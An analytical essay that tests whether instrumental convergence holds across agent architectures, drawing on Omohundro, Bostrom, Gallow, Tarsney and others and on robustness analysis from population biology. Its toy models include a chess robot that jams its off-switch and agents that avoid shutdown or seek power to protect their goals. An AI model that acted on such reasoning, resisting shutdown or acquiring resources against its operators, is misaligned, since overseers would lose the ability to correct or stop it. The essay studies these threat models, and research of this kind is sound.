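# Does instrumental convergence hold for every kind of agent? A robustness analysis across agent architectures

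## The claim about shared drives, and two ways of testing a model

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for so many different final goals that agents with little else in common are likely to pursue them. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and a means only for what it leads to. For example, one person wants a house and another wants to run for office, but both have a use for money, so an observer who knew nothing about their plans could still predict that they would accept more of it. Similarly, according to the thesis, a system whose only purpose is to calculate digits of pi and a system whose only purpose is to make paperclips would both have reason to stay switched on, keep their goals, and gather energy and hardware.

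Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, since it would let people predict something about systems whose goals they cannot read. The thesis is usually stated for almost every intelligent agent, but the arguments for it describe idealized agents, such as ones that rank every outcome on a single scale and never miscalculate. An idealization is an assumption that modellers know is false of the real thing but make anyway, so that they can state or solve the problem at all. To find out how much of the conclusion depends on these idealizations, we need to look at agents with different architectures. An agent's architecture includes what it values, how it forms beliefs and how it chooses.

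### The drives, and the arguments for them

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The first drives on his list are to model one's own workings and to improve them. He argued that a self-improving system will then clarify its goals, write them down as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and come closer and closer to the rational agent of economics. He also argued that it will protect its utility function from modification, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

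Four years later, Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its name and standard wording. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He placed information under cognitive enhancement, and later writers added keeping one's options open. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. With that caution, "convergent drive" can serve as a name for any of the means on these lists.

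Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrated the argument for survival with a chess player. If your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once somebody turns you off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". Bostrom spelled out more of the conditions. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make the goal more likely to come about if it still exists later. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence.

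The reason holds only to the extent that those conditions do. A goal that concerns only the next five minutes gives an agent no reason to survive the next hour. A goal also gives no reason to survive if another agent will serve it equally well. A chess robot loses nothing by its own standards if its owner replaces it with a stronger program that has the same goal. Bostrom made a related point about software that can copy itself or move between bodies. For such an agent, preserving one particular machine may matter little as long as the goal carries on. He therefore thought goal preservation was in a sense more fundamental than survival.

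The argument for goal preservation is that an agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later. Both authors listed exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own contents, so that the agent scores well by changing them. The function might take up so much storage that the agent does better by deleting the parts least likely to matter. And an agent might take on a new goal to make a threat or promise believable. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) described a system that deters others by acquiring a taste for retribution, even at a loss to itself, and showing them that it has done so. He considered these cases odd. The deterrence case looks less odd than the other two, since any agent that has to bargain could find itself in it.

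Resources such as space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any project, so an agent can pursue almost any goal better with more of them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) restates the argument and adds computation to the list. Omohundro concluded in his talk that an agent with an arbitrary goal has no built-in concern about whom it hurts while collecting resources. Bostrom tried to show that even an agent with a modest-looking goal could keep using more resources. His example is an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can spend further resources checking the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value will keep checking as long as no other option has a higher expected value.

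That example assumes that the agent has no notion of "sure enough" and that it gives up nothing it cares about to get the extra resources. Bostrom acknowledged the second assumption. Expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to gather resources easily or to turn raw matter into something useful. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power.

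### Three claims under one name

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom joins with the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that several values would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. One can accept that pursuing a value would help an agent without expecting the agent to pursue it.

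Money would advance many of Thorstad's goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents with several goals will not always pursue one at the expense of the rest. So to predict that an agent will seek power, we need to know what else it values and how much, as well as whether power would be useful to it.

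Even Goal Pursuit leaves open how far agents would go. Most people pursue money in the sense that they want to be paid their salary. Far fewer would seriously harm others to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity, which most people would find unappealing even if they thought they could get it. Arguments about existential risk need what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue some of these values to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He describes two ways an agent's values could support this. The agent might give human disempowerment far too little negative weight, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm.

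The distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit is a good one, and much of the literature blurs it. But the size of the gap depends on the agent. Thorstad's bank robber has scruples that weigh against the money, while a chess robot that values only games of chess has none. Once a means is easy enough, it is a short step from saying that it would help the robot to saying that the robot will use it. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for something to counteract the tendency, so the disagreement is partly about how often that will happen.

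### How the models represent an agent

Most of the formal work uses one of two pictures of choice. The simpler is expected utility. Give every possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)*, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act *a* is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the outcomes and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*. An expected utility maximizer picks the act with the highest total.

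Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins from now on, and its operator is about to switch it off for good. Complying scores 0, because the robot wins no more games. Trying to jam the switch works one time in five and lets the robot win 1,000 more games, so jamming scores 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The robot therefore jams the switch, and it would do so at any chance of success above zero, because its utility counts only games won. Now suppose a second robot's utility also counts games won but subtracts 300 whenever it resists its operator. Jamming now scores 200 − 300 = −100, so this robot complies. Both robots maximize expected utility, and Goal Realization holds for both because staying on would win each of them more games, but only the first robot resists.

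Omohundro expected this picture to fit nearly every system. In a 2008 talk, he said he did not care whether a system's makers used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because all such systems are "subject to the same kinds of pressures". He based this on a theorem in economics. As he summarized it, an agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility, or others can exploit it, making it lose resources without gaining anything it values. In his example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever, burning fuel, because it always prefers the next city. Competitors have an incentive to find such loops and profit from them, so a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove them first, provided the repair does not use too many resources.

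Bostrom was less sure of this step, because agents who don't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or who have a policy of not betting, stand to lose little from some incoherence in their beliefs, and they save the effort of removing it. If Omohundro is right, differences in architecture will disappear as systems improve, and a result about expected utility maximizers will eventually cover almost every powerful agent. If Bostrom is right, some quite capable agents may never become expected utility maximizers, and they would need separate study.

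The second picture, the Markov decision process or MDP, adds time. An agent moves among a set of states. In each state it has some acts available, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the act, however the agent got there. Each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards along the way and multiplies each by a discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

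V = R(*s*₀) + γR(*s*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂) + …

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*₁ the state one step later, and so on. Even the distant future counts almost fully when γ is near 1, but only the present matters when γ is near 0.

A model with three states is enough to see how this works. A robot starts in a hall. It can walk to a workshop or press a switch and enter a state called Off, and it stays in whichever state it enters. Only the hall offers a choice, so there are two policies. If γ is 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. The first weight applies to the hall, which leaves 9 for the state where the robot ends up.

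Suppose the workshop gives a reward of 1 per step and the other two states give 0. Walking to the workshop then has a value of 9 and switching off has a value of 0, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If Off gives the reward of 1 instead and the workshop gives 0, the optimal policy is to press the switch at once. Modellers commonly represent shutdown as a state like Off, whose only exit leads back to itself, and nothing in the map of states makes Off bad for the agent. Proving that agents "tend" to avoid it therefore requires a further assumption about which rewards an agent is likely to have.

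The discount rate matters once an agent has to give up reward to survive. Suppose the robot that likes the workshop immediately loses 3 by walking away from the switch. At γ = 0.9, it still does better to walk away, because the workshop is worth 9, for a net gain of 6. A robot with the same preferences in the same building but with γ = 0.5 does better to switch itself off, because the weights add up to only 2 and the workshop is worth only 1.

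This small model does not accurately describe any real robot. Real environments can't be captured in a short list of states, real systems seldom know the map in advance, and hardly any follow an optimal policy. Population biologists have used models with comparable inaccuracies for a century, and they have a method for deciding which conclusions to take seriously.

### Robustness analysis

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, he reasoned, the shared result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a slogan that *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) takes as the starting point of the modern debate.

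The standard example comes from fish. During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and the catch statistics showed predators gaining ground relative to their prey. When the fleets returned, the proportion shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain this with a pair of equations, which *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) presents in modern form. Let *x* be the number of prey and *y* the number of predators:

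rate of change of *x* = *rx* − *axy*

rate of change of *y* = *bxy* − *my*

Without predators, prey multiply at rate *r*. Predators die at rate *m* and multiply according to how much they eat, which depends on how often they meet prey. The constants *a* and *b* set how much these meetings reduce the prey and increase the predators. The two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle, but their averages over a cycle equal the values at which both rates of change are zero, which are *m/b* for the prey and *r/a* for the predators. Oddly, the prey's average depends on how fast predators die, and the predators' average depends on how fast prey breed.

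Fishing that removes a constant share of both species lowers the prey's growth rate *r* and raises the predators' death rate *m*. The average number of prey, *m/b*, therefore rises, and the average number of predators, *r/a*, falls. With *r* = 1, *a* = 0.1, *m* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.02, the sea holds on average 20 prey and 10 predators (in thousands, say). Fishing that takes 0.2 off *r* and adds 0.2 to *m* changes these averages to 30 and 8. When fishing stops, the change reverses, as seen in the wartime statistics. This effect of fishing is known as the Volterra principle, which also applies to pesticides. A spray that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it can leave more of the pest.

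However, the equations describe real fish very poorly. In this model, prey without predators would multiply without limit, and predators never get full. Adding small extra terms to the equations changes their qualitative behaviour. The principle may therefore be a by-product of one bad model.

Michael Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, used the case to work out what a modeller should do about this. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, a cautionary reply published in 2012, set out his procedure as four steps:

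1. Look for a property that all the models in a group share. Weisberg gave the prey a limit set by crowding in one variant and let the predators get full in another, and the principle survived in both.
2. Find the structure in the models that produces the shared property. Here it is that each population largely controls the growth of the other. The result is a robust theorem, a conditional claim of the form "other things equal, if this structure is present, this result follows".
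3. Interpret the structure empirically. The term *axy* has to stand for something that happens in the sea, namely fish eating fish.
4. Look for the conditions that defeat the theorem. In Volterra's equations a fleet that caught only prey would lower the predators' average and leave the prey's exactly where it was, so the fishing has to hit both.

*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) then distinguished three kinds of robustness and argued that the principle has all of them. Parameter robustness means that the result holds for any positive values of *a*, *b*, *r* and *m*. Structural robustness means that it holds when the mechanism changes, as with crowding or full stomachs. Representational robustness means that it holds in a different kind of model. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the differential equations with computer simulations of individual animals that move, eat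 and breed by chance, and the principle still held. Their final version assumes only that more predators mean fewer prey and that more prey mean more predators. Under those conditions, a poison or a fleet that kills both will raise the number of prey and lower the number of predators.

Where possible, proving a result for a whole class of models is better than collecting models one by one, because the proof shows exactly which assumptions the result depends on and a handful of agreeing examples cannot. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* proves a version of the Volterra principle in this way. It shows that fishing lowers the ratio of predators to prey in any system of equations where, roughly, prey never grow faster as they become more crowded and predators always eat more when there are more prey.

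The same three variations can be applied to models of agents. Changing the discount rate in the hall-and-workshop model varies a parameter, and we have already seen that, with a price of 3, whether the robot avoids shutdown depends on that rate. Replacing the optimal policy with the habits of a trained system, or adding a second agent to the building, changes the structure. Replacing the MDP with an agent that reasons by proof, or with an experiment on a language model, changes the representation. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen regard agreement across representations as the hardest to get and, on the face of it, the most valuable, because the models are more plausibly independent.

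The case of AI looks weaker than the case of fish because its models are less independent of one another. Houkes and Vaesen warn that a result shared by a family of models is only as credible as the family itself, and that agreement among its members doesn't make the family more credible. Thorstad observes that most theorems about power-seeking build on one model, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021. If so, several theorems that agree may provide little more support than one would alone. Philosophers also dispute whether robustness can ever count as evidence about the world, or only shows how widely a result holds across models.

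Failures to reproduce a result are also informative, and for instrumental convergence they may be more informative than successes. Houkes and colleagues give an example from models of scientific communities, which simulate how the flow of information among researchers affects their beliefs. Kevin Zollman's original model represented scientists as gamblers comparing slot machines. Borg and colleagues rebuilt the problem with scientists who exchange arguments, and Zollman's findings did not reappear. They could then identify the assumptions that made the difference, and so the kind of research community for which the original findings hold. If some type of agent does not show a convergent drive, we would similarly want to know which assumption its design breaks.

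### How possibly, and how actually

Robustness concerns the relation between models and leaves open whether any of them explains what a particular system did. To address that question, philosophers use a distinction that goes back to William Dray, who wrote about explanation in history. According to Carl Hempel's account of scientific explanation, the leading one in the 1950s, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen given the laws and the circumstances. Dray replied in 1957 that people often ask for something else. An event puzzles them because it seems impossible, and an explanation succeeds if it can "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened" (Dray, quoted in Pearson 2018, *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*).

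In Dray's example, a radio announcer at a baseball game says that a long fly ball is going to hit high up on the centre-field fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot see how he reached the ball. He had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. This explains how he could have made the catch, but it does not show that he was bound to make it.

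Biologists and philosophers of biology have since come to use the term with more stress on evidence. Robert Brandon, whose account Pearson describes, held that a how-possibly explanation of a trait has some of the evidence it needs and a how-actually explanation has all of it. For an evolutionary adaptation he listed five kinds of evidence, among them that selection on the trait really took place and that the trait is heritable. The ball game can illustrate this as well. A listener at home who merely remembers that there is a platform out there can tell a story about how the catch might have happened. The spectators who watched the fielder climb know how it did. (Whether a how-possibly explanation is an unfinished how-actually one or a separate kind of thing is a point on which accounts differ.)

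*The Volterra Principle Generalized* describes Volterra's equations as a how-possibly explanation of the fishery statistics, since they show that the shift occurs in a very simple model of two populations. To apply this explanation to the Adriatic in 1915, one would want to know that the stocks there controlled each other's growth and that the fleets had been catching both.

The same is true of the hall-and-workshop model. It shows how a machine with no fear of death and no instruction to protect itself could still avoid being shut down. If an actual system avoids shutdown in a test, the model offers one possible explanation. Showing that this explanation is right would take evidence that the system has something like a goal reaching past the moment of shutdown, that it represents shutdown as an obstacle to that goal, and that this is why it avoided shutdown. It might instead have misunderstood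 an instruction or imitated a story in its training data. A drive could hold up in every model anyone has built and still not be the reason this system acted as it did. Conversely, a result that depends on very special assumptions can explain a system that happens to meet them.

### What varies from one agent to the next

Omohundro's chess robot has a single goal, pursues it without error, understands its situation, and has had its goal from the start. A modeller can change each of these assumptions. An agent may value one quantity or several that conflict, and its values may include an operator's wishes or shutdown itself. If nobody knows the goal, the modeller has to decide how likely each candidate is. The agent may follow a provably optimal policy, be a trained network that mostly does what earned reward, or stop once a result is good enough. Some models give the agent a full map of its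 world, while others make it learn the map as it goes or leave it unsure what its own goal is.

How the goals arose matters because whether "most agents would avoid shutdown" is true depends on which agents are counted. Goals that a mathematician draws at random differ greatly from goals that come out of training on human feedback, and a drive could be common among agents with the first kind and rare among agents with the second. The presence of other agents also matters. The chess robot has only an operator with a switch, whereas an agent among equals may find that the resources it could use already belong to someone able to defend them. Bostrom conceded in 2012 that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates the case for shared drives in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

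## Agents that maximize expected utility, with goals unknown

In the simplest variation on Omohundro's chess robot, the robot still reasons flawlessly and picks the act with the highest expected utility, but observers don't know what its utility function rewards. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), both worked out what those observers could still predict. Gallow found three weak tendencies, none of them toward survival. Tarsney found that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses, and that survival usually counts as a gain in power. Their theorems are compatible. Gallow and Tarsney describe the agent's options differently, and they disagree about survival mostly because of an assumption about what a living agent could bring about by doing nothing.

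### Desires drawn at random

Gallow calls each way things could turn out, as far as the agent knows, a world. A function *D* gives each world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies the agent's desires. The agent uses these numbers as utilities when it calculates the expected utility of an act. Since observers know nothing about *D*, Gallow treats it as a random draw that meets three conditions. Every world has the same average desirability, μ. A world's desirability is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it. Finally, observers who learn how much the agent likes some worlds can't infer anything from this about how much it likes the others.

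Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, however detailed its description, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one available act to another as the reverse. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that lay above μ lies the same distance below it, and vice versa, and this reverses the agent's preference between the two acts. So if a robot can only stay on or switch itself off, and this is the last choice it makes, observers should give each act a probability of one half.

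With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the agent's favourite. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choice, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He calls this a "grand world" decision, whereas in a "small world" decision different acts can lead to the same world. He prefers grand worlds because real agents may care how they get what they want. An agent that calculates digits of pi might not want to stop calculating to turn humanity into hardware, and a model that records only the final number of digits can't represent that preference. In a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being the agent's favourite. That minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

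Within those limits, the agent favours acts that leave less to chance. For this result Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all the worlds come from the same bell curve. Suppose that one act leads to a single world for certain, and that two others each spread their probability evenly over four worlds. The expected utility of the certain act is one random number. For each of the others it is an average of four random numbers, and averages tend to land near the middle, so their spread is only half as wide. The highest of the three is more likely to be the one with the wide spread. The agent therefore picks the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. (The certain act is also the likeliest to come last.)

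Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving technology generally leaves less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. And if the agent is very disruptive, its survival may make the future harder to predict than its destruction would.

### Choices that come in sequence

The other two biases appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose an agent will soon choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it gets whichever prize it likes better. Gallow lets the agent care about the change itself, so getting *a* with the new desires and getting *a* with the old ones are different worlds. Changing is best only if getting *a* with the new desires is better than both worlds the agent could reach with the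 old ones. If all three values come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

Gallow thinks the mechanism applies to many other decisions, and he considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item, arguing that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. But Gallow's agent evaluates the future by the desires it has when it chooses, so the bias holds for any agent that fits his model.

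The third bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a new prize each day for ten days, and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Taking the first prize is best only if the agent likes it more than the other nine, so with random desires it waits on the first day nine times out of ten. The bias holds on both main views of how rational agents make a sequence of decisions. A resolute agent commits to a complete plan at the start, and most plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later self will do, and compares today's prize with the best remaining one, which its later self would take.

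Gallow argues that this bias can differ from a drive to survive, though the two look very close because an agent that no longer exists has no choices left. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, up to a limit of ten rounds. Ten of the eleven possible plans begin with playing, so an agent that is equally likely to choose any plan will probably start by risking its life.

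The roulette game gives this result because its safe option rules out every later choice, whereas staying alive usually keeps choices open. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and enter one of nine rooms. For any particular room, the robot is as likely to prefer switching off as entering it, as Gallow's theorem about pairs requires. But switching off is the best of all ten options only one time in ten, so the robot stays on 90% of the time. Gallow has shown that no bias toward survival holds in every decision, but in the many decisions where survival leaves more options open, his third bias favours it.

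He is right, though, that a bias may not matter much. If an agent has a thousand acts to choose from, doubling the chance of one of them only raises it from one in a thousand to one in five hundred. Eliminating humanity might not even count as keeping choices open, since an agent faces many decisions in a world full of other deliberating agents.

I find Gallow's independence condition harder to accept than the rest of his setup.

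Two worlds that differ only in the colour of a button the robot pressed count as separate worlds with unrelated values. But most goals that people describe, such as winning chess games, depend on almost none of these details. An agent that wants to win chess games values huge numbers of worlds equally, and cares a great deal about any act that changes how many games it wins.

### Ranking situations by power

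Tarsney drops the independence condition and asks a narrower question. His agent moves through a finite decision tree. At some points the agent picks a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. There are at least three possible outcomes, finitely many in all, and every path ends in one of them. The agent's strategy gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The lotteries available from a branch are those the agent could still bring about after taking it.

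He too draws the utility function at random. He makes the symmetry assumption, under which a goal is as likely as any version of it that swaps the values of outcomes. The distribution must also give positive probability to every region of possible utility functions and zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. An agent that finds two branches equally good tosses a coin.

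Suppose that some ranking places branch X above branch Y. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence:

- **Weak:** a random agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y.
- **Strict:** a random agent is more likely to choose X than Y.
- **Absolute:** a random agent chooses X with probability 1.

In each case the claim must hold for every random draw that meets his conditions. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and gives four precise definitions of "wider". His Propositions 1 to 4 establish how far each version of power is convergent.

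| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y offers, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after someone relabels the outcomes in Y | Weak, not strict |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after someone relabels the outcomes in Y | Strict, not absolute |

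As an example of inclusion, suppose X offers a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, Y always leads to outcome 1, and half of the agents prefer each outcome. Agents that prefer outcome 2 choose X. Agents that prefer outcome 1 can get it either way, so they toss a coin, and 75% of all agents end up choosing X. The general proof works similarly. An agent in X can do anything it could have done in Y, so it never does worse in X. For any extra lottery in X, some utility function ranks it above everything in Y, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions, which together have a positive probability. However, the agents that tossed a coin would not give up anything to be in X.

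Under interiority, every agent would give up something to choose from X rather than Y, because X offers the agent's favourite lottery in Y and also small adjustments to it. The agent can therefore shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power can improve an agent's position in roughly this way, though he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

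Gallow warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, it is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also apply to what agents would give up for power. If X beats Y by interiority, any agent with a goal will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance to reach X.

Real choices seldom fit either relation, because nearly every act gives something up. Permuted inclusion covers more of them by allowing options to be relabelled. For example, someone who can have tea or coffee seems to have more power than someone who can only have juice, even though the first person can't have juice. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to want the options in Y as a relabelled copy of them, and adding options to the copy can't make it less attractive. This proves weak convergence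 for permuted inclusion.

Tarsney shows with an example why it doesn't prove more. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. These two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

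Permuted interiority prevents such ties. Some agents very slightly prefer Y to its relabelled copy inside X, but they choose X because it also offers small improvements on that copy. As a result, X is favoured overall. An agent that strongly prefers an outcome that only Y makes likely will still choose Y, so the convergence does not hold for every agent.

### Why no complete ranking works

The four relations leave many pairs of branches unranked. By Tarsney's Proposition 5, no ranking can cover every pair and still predict what random agents do. An example with three outcomes shows why. One branch lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice and makes the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of an outcome of its choice to 3/5 and leaves the other two with 1/5 each.

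An easy-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third. It gets an expected utility of 1 by eliminating the bad outcome, but only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 by boosting a good one. A hard-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two. It gets 1/2 by eliminating a bad outcome and 3/5 by boosting the good one. Nearly all random agents will therefore eliminate if nearly all are easy to please, and boost if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both populations, so any ranking of the two options, including a tie, fails for some population of agents.

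To say more, we have to know how the goals arose. For example, if the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents will eliminate. We also have to choose a distribution over goals before we can use Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, to assign a number to a situation.

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking matter less for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No utility function ranks anything above absolute power, and since expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. In the three-outcome case, absolute power gives the hard-to-please agent a utility of 1. It would give up the 3/5 it can get from boosting for any gamble with a better than 60% chance of gaining absolute power, even if failure left it with nothing.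 The easy-to-please agent has no reason to gamble, because it can already get 1 by eliminating the bad outcome.

The argument therefore depends both on an agent's chances of gaining power and on what it can expect if it doesn't seek power. Tarsney acknowledges both conditions, and he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from having absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

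### Could a living agent copy the effects of its own destruction?

Tarsney argues that the options an agent has after its destruction are included in those it has if it survives. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, which gives it one lottery. He supposes, "with a modicum of idealization", that the agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Survival normally makes other lotteries available too, so it is strictly convergent. If these include lotteries that differ slightly from the one after destruction in every direction, survival is absolutely convergent. He treats information similarly, since an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't.

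This step is impossible in Gallow's grand worlds. A world where the robot sits idle differs from one where it no longer exists, and the robot may care about the difference. The step can also fail for an agent that cares only about ordinary results, so the problem remains even if few goals depend on that difference. Suppose the owner of a chess robot plans to scrap it and install a stronger program. If the robot stays on and does nothing, the owner may never install the replacement, and the robot may have no other way to bring that about. The lotteries it could get by surviving then don't include the one that follows its destruction.

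That situation is common in the cases people worry about, because operators usually shut a system down to do something next, such as repair, retrain or replace it. Inclusion then doesn't establish whether survival is favored. Permuted inclusion may still favor survival if the living agent can control other outcomes at least as precisely as its destruction would determine the ones that follow, but in general that supports only weak convergence. The drive to survive therefore depends on the agent's environment, specifically what other people will do once it is gone, as well as on its rationality.

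Both treatments also depend on the agent's goals being random. In their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini argue that the goals future systems will actually have matter more than goals in general. They apply this point to Gallow's negative results as well as to the arguments he criticizes. Tarsney offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything close to random goals.

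### Does a capable agent have to maximize expected utility?

Gallow and Tarsney both assume, as an idealization, that the agent maximizes expected utility. The usual defence is that competition or training should weed out agents that accept sure losses. Omohundro illustrated this exploitation argument with the driver circling between three cities. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument and cites criticisms by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales spells out the argument and concludes that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails can help us work out how to model advanced AI.

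One gap concerns agents that can't compare every pair of options, an ability that expected utility theory requires. Someone might have no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains, even if the seaside week comes with a €50 voucher. If she starts with the seaside week and the voucher, she might swap them for the mountains, then swap the mountains for the seaside week without the voucher, losing €50 for nothing. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up, which means refusing the second swap.

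Nobody can exploit her in this way, yet she isn't an expected utility maximizer. If she had started with the mountains, she might have accepted the swap she now refuses. Tarsney's theorems don't cover her, because his agent ranks the branches ahead of it without regard to its past choices. Later work on shutdown deliberately uses incomplete preferences of this kind.

The argument has a second gap even if every capable agent maximizes expected utility. Omohundro's circling driver looks irrational only if all she cares about is which city she ends up in. If she enjoys driving, she may be maximizing expected utility. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision, for any given act, including switching oneself off, infinitely many sets of desires make that act uniquely best. Avoiding exploitation therefore doesn't by itself commit an agent to any of the convergent drives, which follow only with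 a further assumption about what its goals are likely to concern.

Tarsney considers an agent that dislikes seeking power as such. If such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent, because for any given act, some agents will refuse it no matter what they would gain. He suspects that weak and strict convergence would still hold, since someone who knows nothing about the agent should think an attraction to power as likely as an aversion. This argument depends on that ignorance, so it doesn't apply to developers who deliberately train an aversion into a system and therefore have reason to expect one.

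### From having a goal to having a reason

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes a different step of Bostrom's argument. Almost everyone accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. Bostrom's argument then needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that no available account of what "promotes" means makes this premise both true and frightening.

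On Sharadin's account, an act promotes a goal relative to a particular alternative if it makes the goal more likely than that alternative would. Suppose Artie wants a job and could secure it by writing to either the department chair or the dean. Writing to the chair promotes getting the job when compared with writing to the college president, who would turn Artie down, but not when compared with writing to the dean. Sharadin compares acts in pairs because comparing an act only with what would otherwise happen gives the wrong result. If Artie would otherwise write to the dean, writing to the chair doesn't change the probability of getting the job, but it would be absurd to deny that it promotes the goal.

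Bostrom's premise then also needs to say what acquiring extreme resources is being compared with. Acquiring them rather than none probably does promote almost every goal. But an agent that has only this reason to acquire them is dangerous only when those are its only two options, and one could prevent this by making moderate resources easy to get. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would make an agent dangerous in many more situations, but Sharadin denies that doing so promotes almost every goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

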